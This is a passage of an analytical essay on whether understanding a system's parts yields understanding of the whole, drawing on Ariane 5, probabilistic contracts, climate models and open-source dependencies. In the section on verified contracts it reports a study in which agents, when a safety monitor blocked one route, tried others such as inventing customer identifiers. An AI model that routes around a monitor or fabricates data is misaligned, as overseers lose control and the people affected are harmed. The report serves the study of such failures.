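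A written contract for the inertial system would have helped only if someone had compared it with Ariane 5's new trajectory. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the system's specification. Tests of the complete flight control system used simulated outputs in place of the real units. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure in simulation. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each against how the equipment will be used. This check requires someone who knows the software to talk to someone who knows the rocket.

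### Components that nobody can specify

The Ariane 5 engineers could have written the missing condition in one line. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) point out in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that engineers often can't write such a condition for learned components. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down what a correct output is.

They contrast a tax program with the image-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied. A tax program might calculate income, then deductions, then print the return. Each part's result is either right or wrong given its inputs, so an engineer can tell which part is at fault, and correcting a part never makes the whole program less correct. None of this holds for captions. People disagree about what a good caption is, and even a good model gets some images wrong. Developers therefore report a model's average accuracy over a set of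 examples, and the averages for the parts don't combine into a specification of the whole.

Improving a part can even make the result worse. For one photograph, the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the list of detected objects, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person either. The language model apparently assigned a higher probability to a person wearing glasses than to a bear wearing them.

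Kästner and colleagues answer their own argument by saying that engineers have rarely had good specifications for ordinary software either. In one of their examples, a blog has two plugins, one that replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag by replacing its last two characters. Each plugin does what its author intended. Neither author could have listed every other plugin in advance, yet most plugins work together most of the time.

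Kästner and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system, isolating components from one another, and choosing a safe default for conflicts. A self-driving car may get different target speeds from its cruise control, its map and its emergency braking, and its designers can make it always use the lowest. A similar rule, paying the smaller amount when the invoice and the form differ, would have stopped the €9,000 payment. The insurer could adopt this rule without foreseeing how blurred scans, zeros and typed figures interact. But such a default works only when one choice is clearly safe, and they acknowledge that a default designed for one field is hard to transfer to another.

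For conventional code, AI can now supply some of the missing contracts. In *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models propose a contract for each function in a program, and a solver then searches for inputs that break it, up to a fixed number of steps. In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory. The model first proposes that the function needs a valid address. The solver finds a valid address with fewer than four readable bytes after it, so the model tightens the condition to four readable bytes. A further check tests whether the function's callers already meet the new condition. Without this check, the model could hide any bug by assuming that the bad input never occurs.

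By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 of the 42 fixes that the researchers proposed based on this system's findings. In a separate test on a hobby operating system written largely by AI, the researchers confirmed 21 of the 43 reported bugs. When the solver finds no bug, that result holds only within the search limit and under the inferred contract. It may also depend on the function's current callers. If they all supply four bytes, the function is safe until someone writes a caller that supplies three, which is roughly what happened to Ariane 5.

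### Contracts that hold most of the time

Nobody can guarantee that a learned component is always right, but engineers can try to guarantee a minimum probability that it is. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such guarantees for systems like cars and drones. The tool accepts mathematical proofs verified by the proof checker Lean, results from simulated tests, and assumptions the user takes from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's data sheet.

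The first case is an automatic braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The system takes the middle of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the middle reading is accurate too, whatever the camera reports, because it can't fall outside the range between the radar and laser readings.

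The perception contract therefore needs no testing when both conditions hold, as they do in 35% of the simulated situations. The tool uses all its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system as a black box for the same time gave 91.55%. For a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%, both at 99.9% confidence, so the maximum failure probability was about half as large with the tool.

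These results show that contracts can get more out of a fixed testing budget, even when the system includes a learned component. The results depend on the manufacturers' guarantees being true and on the simulator resembling the road. Vin and colleagues describe both cases as simplified and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. In both cases, engineers can also state the goal exactly, as a minimum distance.

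The arithmetic gets harder with more components. Suppose three contracts each hold with probability 0.99. Each fails at most 1% of the time, and in the worst case the failures never coincide, so at least one contract fails up to 3% of the time. All three therefore hold together with a probability of at least 0.97. In general:

probability that all the contracts hold ≥ 1 − (sum of the individual failure probabilities)

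Subtracting the sum of the contracts' failure probabilities from 1 gives a lower bound on the probability that all the contracts hold. The bound doesn't require failures to be independent, which is a great advantage when suppliers may have built on the same model. But if 200 contracts each hold with probability 0.99, their failure probabilities add up to 2 and the bound is −1, which provides no information because a probability can't be negative.

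| Contracts, each at 0.99 | Guaranteed minimum | Probability if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.134 |

If all 200 contracts always failed together, the probability that they all hold would be 0.99. To guarantee 0.97 for the whole, each contract would have to hold with a probability of about 0.99985. Showing this for one component with 99% confidence takes roughly 31,000 tests without a failure. The claims service has 400 packages, not counting the models.

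Correlated failures help somewhat in this calculation, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs in total. They are harmful when a component and its backup fail together, as the two inertial units showed. The probabilities also don't show whether the contracts are compatible. The document model and the payment agent could both keep their contracts every time, and the customer would still get €4.50.

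### Contracts around language-model agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting contracts of this kind around agents. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed. One layer checks the robot's plan against the instruction and the rules. A second checks whether current conditions in the building allow the robot to act, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. A third limits speed and force while the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The paper argues that no single safeguard could do all three jobs, because the information they require becomes available at different times.

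Bensalem and colleagues report no experiment in this position paper, and they acknowledge several gaps. The steps of an agent's run depend on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods don't give valid estimates of the probabilities. If the developer replaces the underlying model, someone has to measure them all again. An ordinary contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, however slightly. They would like contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation, which requires measuring how far one behaviour is from another. This is simple for speeds and distances, but nobody has a satisfactory measure for the meaning of a plan. Their framework also covers only one agent at a time.

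*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies and found no general method for verifying an arbitrary arrangement of agents from its parts. The two studies that addressed multiple agents modelled the whole system as a single machine, and so gave up the main benefit of contracts. A later check found 11 relevant records that the survey had missed, so its negative findings aren't conclusive. Dantas and colleagues suggest contracts between agents as a way forward, but describe adapting them to unpredictable outputs as an open challenge.

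They consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language, and 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may well do much better, but the underlying difficulty would remain, because a verifier that works from a wrong translation can still report that it found no violation. In an unfamiliar field, there may be no correct version to check the translation against.

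### What a verified contract leaves out

If a solver proves that the fraud scorer never gives an invoice above €5,000 a score below 30, the insurer can rely on that result but may not learn why it is true. The solver might have ruled out every exception in a proof too long for anyone to follow.

Some proofs do explain why a system works. In the braking system, a person can follow the reasoning from accurate distances to braking to a safe gap, and see why the camera doesn't matter in good conditions. For the situations that only testing covers, Vin and colleagues give a probability but no explanation.

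The proof about the scorer would not have prevented the €9,000 payment either, because the scorer received an invoice for €0 and so met its contract. Dantas and colleagues warn of a "completeness illusion", in which people take a certificate for one specification as a certificate of safety. They report a study of two open-weight models in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, for example by inventing customer identifiers. No other researchers have replicated those figures.

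Contracts meet some of the earlier tests of understanding better than others. They help with repair, because a new component can replace an old one without anyone rechecking the rest, as long as it assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one. They help explain a failure if some component has broken its contract. They help little in predicting behaviour that no contract covers.

Many engineers would say that contracts between components are enough. Kästner and colleagues observe that people divide complex systems into parts because nobody has the mental capacity to deal with the whole, and that imperfect divisions mostly work. An interface is meant to let someone use a component without understanding its interior. Civil aviation regulators already accept structured arguments that combine different kinds of evidence. On this view, requiring whole-system understanding sets a standard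 that no large engineered system has ever met, and the money would be better spent on testing.

That argument is persuasive for a braking system, where people broadly agree on what must not happen and can state it in metres, but it is weaker for the claims service. Contracts remove the need to know how every component works, but someone still has to decide what the service as a whole must never do, and the suppliers' specialists are badly placed to do so. After the insurer lost €9,000, its engineers could write in one line the missing condition that the amount paid must be the amount the fraud scorer assessed. To write it beforehand, they would have needed someone who knew the service handled two different amounts.

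## What have climate models shown about well-understood parts in a complex whole?

Climate scientists have faced a similar difficulty for about half a century. A global climate model calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land affect one another. Specialists know many of its parts very well, but *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (Yale Climate Connections, 2025) explains that such a model has more than a million lines of code, draws on dozens of scientific subfields, and is too complex for any individual scientist to understand fully. Unlike the insurer's suppliers, climate modellers publish much of what their models do, so outsiders can see how much knowing the parts has helped them understand the whole.

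### Coupling, parameterisation and tuning

A climate model divides the air and the sea into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, water and heat pass between them in each short time step. Separate modules handle the atmosphere, the ocean, sea ice and land. *Coupling* means that these modules exchange results while the model runs. For example, winds from the atmosphere module push the surface water in the ocean module, which returns a new surface temperature that changes the winds.

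Many clouds are much smaller than a box, so the model can't simulate them individually. Modellers instead write a *parameterisation*, a simplified rule that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a box from the box's average conditions, such as temperature and humidity.

These rules contain numbers that nobody knows exactly. *Tuning* means adjusting them until the model's output fits observations. For example, when researchers ran CESM2, a leading American model, on a coarser grid, they lowered the size at which cloud ice counts as snow from 500 to 200 micrometres. They did this so that the simulated planet would take in as much energy as it gave off, not because they had learned anything new about snow.

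Tuning a climate model can hide errors in its parts. Suppose a faulty ocean module makes the simulated planet 0.5°C too warm, and a modeller brings the temperature back to the right value by making the clouds reflect a little more sunlight. If somebody later corrects the ocean module, the model becomes 0.5°C too cold and the clouds appear to be at fault. Something similar happened with the image captions, where correcting one part made the final result worse.

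### The argument that errors can't be traced

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to understand a climate model through its parts. O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, reconstructs their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Modules act on one another throughout a run. Nobody can get the same output by running each module alone and combining the results.
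2. Modellers develop and test a new parameterisation inside the model they already have, so its design depends on the parts that are already there.
3. They also add *kludges*, inelegant fixes that improve the model as it stands but may have no wider justification.
4. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which are then hard to remove. Wimsatt called this *generative entrenchment*.
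5. So nobody can assess a module on its own, or determine how much it contributes to the model's successes and failures.

Lenhard and Winsberg call the situation in the first two steps *fuzzy modularity*. The model has separate modules, but people can't manage them separately. The result is a form of *confirmation holism*, the view that evidence tests a whole set of assumptions together and can't single out one of them. A wrong temperature shows that something in the model is wrong, but not which part. Lenhard and Winsberg therefore expect different models to keep producing different forecasts.

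Lenhard argues in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) that this is a general problem with simulation. Complex models need some parameterisation, tuning and kludges, all of which erode modularity. Even if a model starts out nearly decomposable, each round of adjustment ties choices in one module to choices in another. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker describe a "dilemma of growth" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, in which scientists need complex models to understand a complex planet, but the added complexity makes the models harder to understand.

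Lenhard thinks modellers can still gain a weaker, "pragmatic" understanding. They get a feel for which adjustments produce which behaviour, even though they can't derive that behaviour from principles. Someone with this kind of understanding of the claims service could probably repair some of its faults but might be unable to explain them.

### Errors that modellers did trace

O'Loughlin objects that it is unclear what would satisfy Lenhard and Winsberg, who acknowledge that modellers have tracked down some errors. If modellers attribute an error to the cloud rules, a sceptic can always reply that some other part may have contributed, and then no diagnosis could count against the argument.

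The third objection is more interesting for AI. Lenhard and Winsberg took much of their evidence from projects that compare many models, such as the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989. Its 31 modelling groups all ran their atmosphere models with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, but many of the disagreements between the models remained unexplained. O'Loughlin points out that the models differed in many ways at once, and that knowledge of how each had been built and tuned mostly stayed at the institution that developed it. The failure to explain the disagreements could therefore have come from scattered knowledge as well as from tangled code, and better communication would help only with the scattered knowledge.

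Ten years before the project began, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to change only one thing in a model at a time. Groups that had built their models separately couldn't follow this law when comparing them.

Even so, some of the project's 26 diagnostic subprojects found sources of error. O'Loughlin describes one from 1995, in which Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 models. In some of them, the calculated flow of heat through the southern oceans went north when it should have gone south. The researchers suspected the clouds, because earlier work had shown that clouds differed between models. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed values and recalculated the flow, it went in the right direction.

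A climate model's errors can come from parts other than the most obvious one. Another team compared four models that had started from the same code, three of which used the same rule for convective clouds. Differences in how the models handled land and radiation seemed to affect their errors more than the cloud rule did.

O'Loughlin suggests that modellers compile an *error repertoire*, a record of past errors, their sources and how they were found. Before looking at new results, modellers would also write down which errors they expected. O'Loughlin would start with three or four models and involve their developers, but concedes that the repertoire might be of little use for other models.

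### Models that were unexpectedly sensitive

A harder test came with the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which compares models that include both the atmosphere and the oceans. Several of them had an unexpectedly high *climate sensitivity*, which is roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A simple formula gives an estimate:

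climate sensitivity = extra energy trapped ÷ extra energy shed per degree of warming

Suppose doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.6 watts per square metre, and the planet sheds 1.2 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms. It then warms by 3°C. If warming also reduces the cloud cover that reflects sunlight, the net increase in heat loss might be only 0.8 watts per square metre for each degree, and the planet would warm by 4.5°C.

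Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, compared 27 of the new models with 28 from the previous generation. Every modelling group had run the same experiment, suddenly quadrupling carbon dioxide and then holding it constant. The range of sensitivities widened from 2.1–4.7°C to 1.8–5.6°C, and ten of the new models exceeded 4.5°C, the top of the range that scientists then considered likely. The average rose from 3.3°C to 3.9°C, but the increase was not statistically significant.

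Zelinka and colleagues split each model's response to warming into contributions from clouds, water vapour, ice and other processes. On average, only the cloud contribution had changed much from the older models. The new models shed less energy per degree of warming, which accounted for 61% of the rise in average sensitivity. They also trapped slightly more energy initially, which accounted for 20%. The rest came from a change in how the two quantities vary together.

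Most of the change in the clouds involved low clouds outside the tropics. A plausible reason is that these clouds contain more liquid and less ice in the new models, which leaves less ice to melt as the climate warms. In the older models, warming turned a lot of cloud ice into droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so limit further warming. Zelinka and colleagues left confirmation to later work and warned that their explanation of the average may not apply to every model.

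The most sensitive models are a good example of an interaction. The energy they trapped and the energy they shed per degree of warming were both within the range of the older models, so a specialist who checked either quantity separately would have seen nothing unusual. In the older generation, the models that shed the least also trapped the least, which kept their sensitivity down, but in the new generation the models that shed the least trapped an average amount. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* likewise attributes the wider range of sensitivities to a changed relationship between trapped energy and cloud effects.

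### Swapping the cloud rules in one model

CESM2 was among the highly sensitive models. According to *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* (2019), part of the increase in sensitivity came from adjusting the model to reproduce the twentieth-century temperature trend. Changes that made the model less sensitive to aerosols (small airborne particles) also altered how its clouds responded to warming. This is the kind of entanglement Lenhard and Winsberg described. But O'Loughlin cites the same model as a success because its developers ran it nearly 300 times and identified the cloud components as the main reason new emissions data made it too warm.

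Researchers later put older cloud rules back into a coarser version of CESM2, one set at a time:

| Cloud rules | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All new | 6.1°C |
| Old rule for ice formation | 3.8°C |
| Old rules for droplets, rain and snow | 4.3°C |
| Old rules for turbulence and shallow clouds | 6.2°C |
| All old | 3.7°C |

The new turbulence rules evidently weren't responsible for the increase in sensitivity, while the other two sets were. Restoring the old ice rule lowers the sensitivity by 2.3°C and restoring the old droplet rules lowers it by 1.8°C, a total of 4.1°C, but restoring all the old rules together lowers it by only 2.4°C. The two effects presumably overlap, since both sets of rules affect how much ice the clouds contain. So O'Loughlin is right that modellers can find the parts responsible, but Lenhard and Winsberg have reason to doubt that anyone can say how much each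 part contributes.

The researchers also found a more specific fault in the code's cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Modellers had added the cap to stop an older ice rule from producing too many crystals, and nobody had updated it when the new rule was introduced. Like the alignment function on Ariane 5, it stayed in the code after the conditions it was written for had changed. Removing the cap lowered the sensitivity to 5.0°C, but in some regions produced about ten times as many crystals as observers have measured. Shortening the time step for the cloud calculations from 600 to 75 seconds largely solved that problem, and the two changes together lowered the sensitivity to 4.0°C.

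Past climates provided a separate check. Geological evidence suggests that the planet was 4.4–6.8°C colder at the height of the last ice age. The unmodified model made it 9.0°C colder after 100 simulated years, while the version with both changes made it 6.4°C colder.

This is strong evidence that the changes improved the model, but they may not have corrected the right error. In *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference talk, the philosopher L. A. Castillo Brache notes that a change to the cloud rules might work only because something elsewhere in the model compensates for it. Castillo Brache concludes that replacing parts one at a time can do much to answer the worry about holism, but has limits. The role of the ice rule is also in doubt. *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* reports that when researchers used satellite data to constrain the simulated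 clouds, very different treatments of ice formation all produced clouds that strongly amplified warming.

### Could people diagnose AI systems in the same way?

Climate modellers could make these diagnoses because they had shared experiments, many comparable models, parts they could swap and public output. None of the climate scientists or philosophers discussed here were writing about deployed AI systems, so the comparison that follows is an inference.

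Public benchmarks give AI developers shared experiments for foundation models. The equivalent for assembled systems would have thirty insurers process the same 10,000 claims, including some with blurred invoices, and record what each component passed to the next. Insurers have little commercial reason to do this. Their services are also less comparable than climate models, which all represent the same planet. Two insurers may pay different amounts for the same damage because their policies differ, so a disagreement needn't mean either made an error.

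In some ways, swapping parts is easier for the insurer than for climate modelers. Replaying a claim takes far less computing than simulating a century of climate, and the insurer's engineers could try a different fraud scorer while leaving the rest of the service unchanged. But the researchers who worked on CESM2 had the source code for both the old and new rules, and could remove a single cap inside a module. The insurer can do that with its own scaffold and the open-source packages, but probably not with the vendor's scorer. Suppliers can also withdraw old versions or change several things in one update, which makes it hard to follow Schneider's law.

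Zelinka and colleagues could study 27 models because modelling groups put their output in a public archive. The insurer would find it harder to publish its output, because claims contain personal data and suppliers have commercial reasons to keep the workings of their products secret. It could still record every message between its own components. Those messages wouldn't explain why the scorer gave a particular score, but they would have revealed the zero.

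Climate scientists can also measure the effects of clouds, ice and water vapour in a common unit, watts per square metre, and add them up. Zelinka and colleagues found that on average the sum came very close to the total effect. Nobody has a comparable unit for the effects of a blurred scan, a software package and a fraud score. If the insurer counted the euros that each component could have saved, the package, the scorer and the payment agent would add up to €27,000, because each could have prevented the whole €9,000 payment.

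## Does reviewing each open-source package make the resulting software understood?

Climate modellers could trace some of their errors because they could read the code. Anyone can also read the code of the insurer's 400 or so open-source packages, and open-source developers have reviewed one another's work in public for decades. If studying the parts of a system ever adds up to understanding the whole, it should do so with open-source software.

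### A network that nobody planned

A package's *maintainers* are the people who can publish new versions of it on a public registry. When a programmer installs a package, the installer also fetches the packages that package needs, then the packages those need, and so on. A *transitive dependency* is a package that a program relies on only because another package uses it. About 360 of the insurer's packages are transitive dependencies.

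*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped this network for npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Its data ends in April 2018, when npm had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. Anyone who installed an average package was trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average package named only 2.8 others directly, up from 1.3 in 2011, but small increases at each level multiply down the chain. At least 134,774 other packages depended, directly or indirectly, on each of the five most widely used packages, and 20 maintainers together could affect more than half the registry.

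For more recent figures, Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems, including these four:

| Ecosystem | Chosen directly | Transitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript (npm) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 |
| Java (Maven) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| Rust (Cargo) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 28.8 |
| Python (PyPI) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 |

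The npm total isn't comparable to the similar one from 2018, because Arafat studied only popular projects and included packages that only a project's own developers need, for example to test it. There is also a lot of variation around the averages, and Arafat did not count maintainers.

Review happens one project at a time. When a contributor proposes a change, a maintainer reads it and decides whether to accept it. The maintainer can judge whether the change suits the package, but rarely sees the programs that use the package. Many packages don't get even that much review. Zimmermann and colleagues found an average of 1.35 maintainers per package, so there was often no second person to check the first one's work. npm had no systematic vetting either, and any package could do whatever the program that used it could do, so a package for formatting dates could have read the insurer's customer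 files.

Many npm packages depend on a small number of maintainers, which makes npm fragile but also means fewer people need vetting. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts. This would make the packages more trustworthy, but nobody would know more about how a particular 400 of them behave together.

### Three failures

In March 2016, a programmer withdrew more than a hundred packages from npm after a dispute over a package name. One of them was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a chosen length. Programmers around the world couldn't install or build their software. Any of them could have understood left-pad in a minute, but many had never heard of it because it was a transitive dependency. Nobody had a view of the dependency structure that showed how much software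 needed those 11 lines. npm restored the package within hours. Zimmermann and colleagues noticed that growth in dependencies slowed around this time, and thought left-pad was the likely reason.

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a Java package that programs use to record events. Log4j treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. Looking up extra information for a log entry is convenient, and recording what users type is routine, but the combination let an attacker take over a server by sending it such text, perhaps in a login form, and waiting for the server to record it.

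Log4j's maintainers published a fix quickly, and specialists soon understood the flaw. But many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, which was often included inside other packages or in products they had bought. Even with a good explanation of the component, they had to search for where it was used.

The third case involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Someone spent about two years earning the trust of its maintainer, became a maintainer too, and in early 2024 published versions with a hidden back door. Part of the code that activated it was in the release files but not in the public source that a reviewer would normally read. So even a flawless review of that source would have described different software from what people installed. Five years earlier, Zimmermann and colleagues had pointed out a similar gap in npm, which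 did not require a published package to have any link to public source code.

### What a list of ingredients tells its reader

Governments have mostly responded to such failures by promoting the *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries, recommends that each entry give a component's name, version, producer and licence, and show which components include which others. Each entry should also give a hash, a short code calculated from the component's file that changes if the file changes. The 2021 edition covered only top-level components, but the new one also covers transitive dependencies. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. This is guidance,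 but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide an SBOM.

Accurate SBOMs would have helped a great deal with Log4Shell, because a company could have searched them for Log4j. The company could also have seen that it used left-pad, but not that left-pad was about to disappear. SBOMs would have done little to expose the XZ Utils backdoor, because the listed name and version were genuine and the listed hash would have matched the tampered release.

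An SBOM for the claims service would list the package that turns blank numbers into zeros, along with 399 others. It would not record that the package does this, or the context assumptions of the components that receive the zeros. The insurer could use the SBOM to check whether it uses the package, but not to find out what happens to a €9,000 claim with a blurred invoice. CISA describes an SBOM alone as data that somebody still has to analyse.

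CISA expects the recipient of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a newly discovered flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. This works only if the list is nearly complete. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that two common tools, Syft and Trivy, listed 43.78% and 32.71% of the dependencies in JavaScript projects, and 100% and 83.85% of those in Rust projects. Both produced an empty list when a project had no lockfile, the file that records the exact version of every installed package.

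Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that one of its JavaScript programs contains a flawed package. It runs a tool that finds 43.78% of packages, misses the rest at random and never lists a package that isn't there. The flawed package does not appear on the list. The chance that the program contains it anyway is:

(0.5 × 0.5622) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5622 + 0.5) ≈ 0.36

The insurer has learned something but should keep investigating. CISA justifies its stricter expectations partly by saying that SBOM data has improved enough for recipients to expect it to be accurate, but that seems premature, at least for JavaScript.

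Other studies found similar problems. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine tools examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. The SBOMs that the code-hosting site GitHub generates automatically often lack exact versions. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a security tool that reads one must then either warn about flaws that the installed version may not have, or ignore the component. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), every tool tested was less than 20% accurate at identifying suppliers and licences, often because the projects had recorded them badly. A correct supplier name would tell the insurer whom to ask about a component. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that immature tools are a significant barrier to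 using SBOMs at all.

### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary SBOM has no fields for much of the important information about a model, such as its training data. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, June 2025) outlined an extended version. The working group published a voluntary list of minimum elements the following May (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), in seven categories: the document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance.

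Some of these elements come closer to an explanation than anything in an ordinary SBOM. A model's entry should describe its known limitations and the model it was made from. The system's entry should describe how data flows between components. For the claims service, that entry would show that the invoice amount passes through a package to the fraud scorer, and that the figure the customer typed goes to the payment agent. An attentive reader might then ask why the service has two amounts. But the guidance doesn't cover what each component does to the data, so the entry would probably still omit the blank that becomes a zero. The Working Group acknowledges that a list alone is not enough to make the supply chain more secure.

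People who share models publicly don't yet record much of this information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public platform with nearly three million models. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Every document had the required basic fields, such as a serial number, but the section on how the model works, its limits and its risks was only 19.51% complete on average. About 39% of the documents named a dataset.

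These scores partly reflect how well the tool extracts information. Almost every model scored exactly 40% in one category. Two of that category's fields were empty in all 97,940 documents, which suggests that the tool wasn't finding that information anywhere, though even a better tool couldn't extract information that nobody had written down.

### Models with unknown parents

Most models on Hugging Face are adaptations of other models, so a *lineage record*, which names the parent model, is the equivalent of a dependency list. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,751,212 models on the platform in March 2026 and found usable lineage records for only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had no usable record. Original models, which have no parent to record, explain little of this gap, because by Lan and colleagues' count 99.6% of the models are fine-tuned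 from others. If a variant's parent is unknown, nobody can check whether the variant inherited a flaw from it.

It is less clear how often the existing records are wrong. Lan and colleagues say that users frequently copy records from other models or edit them in ways that hide the true parent. But *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared two places where a model's parent may appear and found no contradictions when both were filled in. This is weak evidence that the records are right, because someone who copies a model's files may well copy the same mistake in both places. Hugging Face has no way to verify the records, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out, and they can be wrong even when nobody means to deceive.

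Researchers can sometimes recover a model's lineage by comparing it with other models. Fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to a model's billions of learned numbers, so related models remain similar enough to recognise. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that samples numbers from the same positions in two models and measures their similarity, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated models. A compressed copy of one model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on real models, the tool combined this measure with three others and found the correct parent for all 13 models that had one in its database. The test was small, and the tool is designed to return no answer when the evidence is weak.

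The tool can't detect when one model has learned from another's outputs, because the two models' internal numbers may not be similar. So it would not reveal that the insurer's fraud vendor had labeled its training data with the laboratory's model.

### Tools that change under the same name

Agents increasingly use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anyone can list a tool server on its public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers on the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had changed their description or address while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may just be better wording, but 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their name.

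The registry doesn't record what the tools do in any version of a server. An engineer could review a tool server thoroughly before connecting the payment agent to it, and still couldn't tell from the registry if the tools later behaved differently.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of showing signs of a serious security weakness. But when Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's warnings by hand, only 56% were correct.

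### When AI does the reviewing

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The flaws had survived for years (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Generations of human reviewers had missed them, even though PHP is so widely used.

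So automated review can evidently improve people's knowledge of a single component, but it also shortens the time they have to act on that knowledge. Popular AI reports that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and test the repairs. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes were out. Operators still had to find and update their own copies of PHP, much as they had with Log4j, and some took their websites offline in the meantime.

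More findings also mean more work for maintainers and users. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), a survey of people who publish on npm, respondents complained that they already received too many security alerts to tell which ones mattered.

AI could do more than speed up the review of individual packages. A program can check whether a release matches its public source, which might have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, and a language model could trace a value through all 400 of the insurer's packages. But somebody has to request that kind of review. An AI auditor checking only for security flaws would probably find none in the package that turns blanks into zeros, and that finding would be correct.

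### Software that mostly works

One objection is that open-source software works well enough for banks, hospitals and AI laboratories to run on it every day, though hardly any of them understand their transitive dependencies. The alarming numbers also measure exposure more than harm. Zimmermann and colleagues found that up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw, but a program can include a flawed package without using the faulty part. When something breaks, thousands of people can look for the cause, and they often fix it within days.

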